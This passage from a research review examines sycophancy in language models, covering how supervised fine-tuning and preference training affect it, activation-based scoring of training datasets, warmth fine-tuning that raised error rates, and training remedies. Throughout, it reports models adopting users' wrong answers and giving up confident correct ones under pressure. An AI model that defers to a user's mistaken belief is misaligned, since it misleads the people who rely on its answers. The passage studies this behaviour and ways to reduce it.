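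Sycophancy was already present after SFT. In the Tulu 3 family, the SFT checkpoint gave in to the user most often, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage.

An objection that named another answer had a stronger effect. The trained models adopted a wrong answer in 12% to 52% of cases when the user suggested it before the question, and in 61% to 100% when the user suggested it after the models had answered. OLMo 2 gave up even the answers it was most confident in. Yao and colleagues call this compliance rather than learning from evidence, because a model weighing evidence would be harder to sway when it was more confident. Qwen2.5 did behave that way, and kept about three quarters of the answers it was most confident in.

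These results help explain the odd pattern on SycEval. Every SycEval rebuttal names a wrong answer, and half come before the question, where base models also defer. The test never uses the bare objection that base models mostly withstood. When the rebuttal comes after the answer, the text given to a base model also ends with the words "Revised Answer:", which strongly suggests that a different answer should follow. SFT then probably made the models firmer about school maths, so they gave way less often. This is an inference, because Yang and colleagues didn't measure firmness. It would also explain the rise on medical questions if training made the models less sure of those.

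Both studies found that, after SFT, giving way became less common in Tulu 3 with preference training and more common in the OLMo models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues add some evidence that sycophancy originates early. Of the four persona vectors they followed through pretraining, only the sycophantic one stayed close to where it started.

Yao and colleagues cite two results that are harder to reconcile. One team found that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers after a bare challenge, and another found that this behavior grew mainly during preference training. The conversations Yao and colleagues tested lasted only two turns and required the model to answer with a single letter. They had to leave out the OLMo 2 base model because it stopped giving a letter in the second turn.

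### Scoring the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out which training examples teach sycophancy. They took 450 items from Perez's test and recorded each model's activations when it gave the answer that agreed with the user and when it gave the other one. The average difference is a sycophancy direction, much like a persona vector. They then ran samples of each training dataset through the model and gave each example the score

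$$s = (\bar{a} - \mu) \cdot \hat{v}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over the assistant's words, $\mu$ is the average over the model's training data, and $\hat{v}$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. If a reply differs from the average by (0.10, −0.05) and the direction is (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.08 − 0.03, or 0.05. Zero marks an average training example.

To check that the direction affected behaviour, they added it to the models' activations while the models answered 20 leading questions, such as one from a person who wanted praise for a wedding toast comparing marriage to a dishwasher. On a scale from 0 to 100, sycophancy rose from 23 to 50 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tulu 3. In OLMo 3 it rose by less than a point, but subtracting the direction lowered it by 11 points.

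SFT and preference data had similar average scores, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from SFT. The models were also trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs. Yang and colleagues infer that most of a model's exposure to sycophancy comes from SFT.

But it is hard to judge the examples' effect from their number, because DPO trains on the difference between two replies. In all three models, the preferred replies scored higher for sycophancy on average than the rejected ones. That difference would push a model towards sycophancy even if both replies had low scores.

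The table shows the scores for some of the datasets. Each column has its own zero point, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Dataset | User's half | Assistant's half | Tulu 3 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | volunteers | usually other volunteers | −0.020 | −0.016 |
| No Robots | paid writers | paid writers, possibly the same ones | −0.012 | no score |
| Persona-based algebra | a model | a model | −0.010 | +0.071 |
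| WildChat | real users | ChatGPT | +0.008 | +0.041 |
| Persona-based grade-school maths | a model | a model | +0.072 | +0.168 |

The highest-scoring examples make it doubtful that dialogues written by people teach the least sycophancy and synthetic ones the most. In a typical high-scoring example for Tulu 3, the assistant works out what Mr Johnson will pay for tickets and snacks when he takes his three children to a swimming pool. The dialogue contains no opinion for the assistant to agree with. SmolLM3's highest-scoring dataset consists of summaries, such as one of a friendly email about meetings and a possible publication. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring datasets often contain cheerful words and named people, so the direction may measure tone and subject as well as agreement.

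The order of the datasets also depends on which checkpoint is used to score them. When Yang and colleagues scored Tulu 3's datasets with the base model instead of the final one, the rank correlation between the two orders was only 0.18 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). It was 0.66 for SmolLM3 and 0.91 for OLMo 3. OLMo 3 has the most stable ranking, but it is also the model in which adding the direction had almost no effect.

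Human writing may get low scores regardless of its content. Yang and colleagues scored replies that people had written on Reddit, and the popular ones averaged −0.142 under Tulu 3, far below any dataset in that model's training mixture. They attribute part of the low score to style. OpenAssistant and No Robots may score low for the same reason, and the difference between their scores is within the margin of error.

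Even if the scores were reliable, the ranking couldn't show whether single authorship matters. OpenAssistant isn't single-author, and No Robots may not be either. The persona-based maths problems do have a single author, but it is a model. The grade-school problems in that group have the highest scores in the table, while the algebra problems scored about the same as No Robots in Tulu 3.

### Warmer replies to the same users

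An experiment can show more than a ranking because researchers can change only the replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations from ShareGPT, kept the users' messages, and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies to sound warmer, instructing it to preserve the meaning and facts. They then used SFT to train five models on the rewritten conversations, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama.

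The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On average, their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher. The gap grew to 11 points when the user added a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and to 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

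Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold and concise. The cold models did about as well as the original models or better, so fine-tuning in itself wasn't the cause. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, apart from the smallest model on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

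This is the best evidence that the style of the assistant's replies can cause sycophancy without any new preference training. It fits the persona selection model, since people who write warmly also tend to soften bad news, and a model trained to sound like them may learn to do the same. However, the models had all been through assistant training already, so they may have learned to link warmth with agreement at an earlier stage. Ibrahim and colleagues also checked only 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals, so some of the others may have left out a correction.

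The result matters for scripted dialogues because their writers often had instructions to be warm. OpenAssistant's volunteers had to be friendly, and the assistant in Anthropic's first prompt was polite and emotionally aware. But those instructions would have had the same effect whether one person or two wrote the dialogue. Warm replies can also be frank, as when the assistant in Anthropic's prompt told an anxious job applicant that it didn't want to raise false hopes. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on such replies, perhaps from skilled therapists, but haven't tested the idea.

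### What a single author might add

The link from single authorship to sycophancy is still conjecture. Shapira and colleagues published the closest version, which they call the author-coupling conjecture. Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. If they share the mistake, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the user's message also rates the replies.

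For example, a contractor who thinks Cusco is Peru's capital might ask for a short history of "the capital, Cusco" and prefer the reply that doesn't object. A second rater might notice the mistake. Anthropic's early contractors, Llama 2's annotators and visitors to Chatbot Arena all rated replies to messages they had written themselves. The Chatbot Arena visitors showed the strongest preference for agreeing with invalid moral claims, but the three collections of ratings differ in many other ways. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their conjecture, which concerns people who rate replies, not people who write them.

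A similar argument applies to people who write demonstrations. A writer inventing a user will mostly give that user beliefs the writer thinks are true, then have the assistant agree. Suppose scripted users are right in 95% of the dialogues where they state a belief, and the assistant always responds correctly. A model trained on these dialogues should agree 95% of the time when it has no information about the subject. If real users are right about only 60 of 100 such claims, the model will agree with 38 of the 40 false ones, even though every reply it was trained on was correct.

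When the writer is mistaken, nobody else is there to notice. That may be how the false claim about Jefferson and the Constitution went uncorrected in Anthropic's prompt. But a single writer can also easily invent a mistaken user for the assistant to correct, just as Llama 2's annotators invented requests for the assistant to refuse. No one seems to have counted how often scripted users are wrong, or how often the assistant corrects them.

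### Remedies in the training data

Wei and colleagues' remedy for sycophancy targets this correlation between users' beliefs and the truth. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes the remedy as adding synthetic examples in which the user's stated view gives no clue to the correct answer. If the user is wrong in half of these examples, a model that always agrees will also be wrong in half, so it can lower its loss only by ignoring the user's opinion and using what it has learned about the subject.

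Later methods build on this. Pressure-Tune adds conversations in which the user pushes back and the assistant explains its reasoning. Fine-tuning against sycophancy can damage a model's general abilities, so another team trained only the parts of the network that seemed responsible for sycophancy.

All these methods need to know the right answers. Mytsyk and colleagues avoid this with a reward based on a technique for getting honest answers from groups of people. The model answers the same question many times, and each time it also predicts how often the other attempts will give each answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the attempts predicted. The main part of the reward is

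$$\log \frac{\text{actual share of the answer}}{\text{predicted share of the answer}}$$

Suppose a user insists that a false statement is true. If 60% of the attempts still call it false, and the typical prediction was 40%, each of those attempts earns log 1.5, or about +0.41. The other 40% agree with the user, compared with a typical prediction of 60%, so each loses about 0.41. A second part of the reward encourages accurate predictions, and the method stopped working without it.

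On a set of true-or-false questions asked under pressure, the share of answers the model changed fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. The gain in accuracy matters as much as the drop in changed answers, because a model that had only become less likely to change its answers would also keep wrong ones when users correctly objected. Synthetic examples in the style of Wei and colleagues worked about as well and needed much less computation, so the new reward is mainly useful where nobody has the correct answers.
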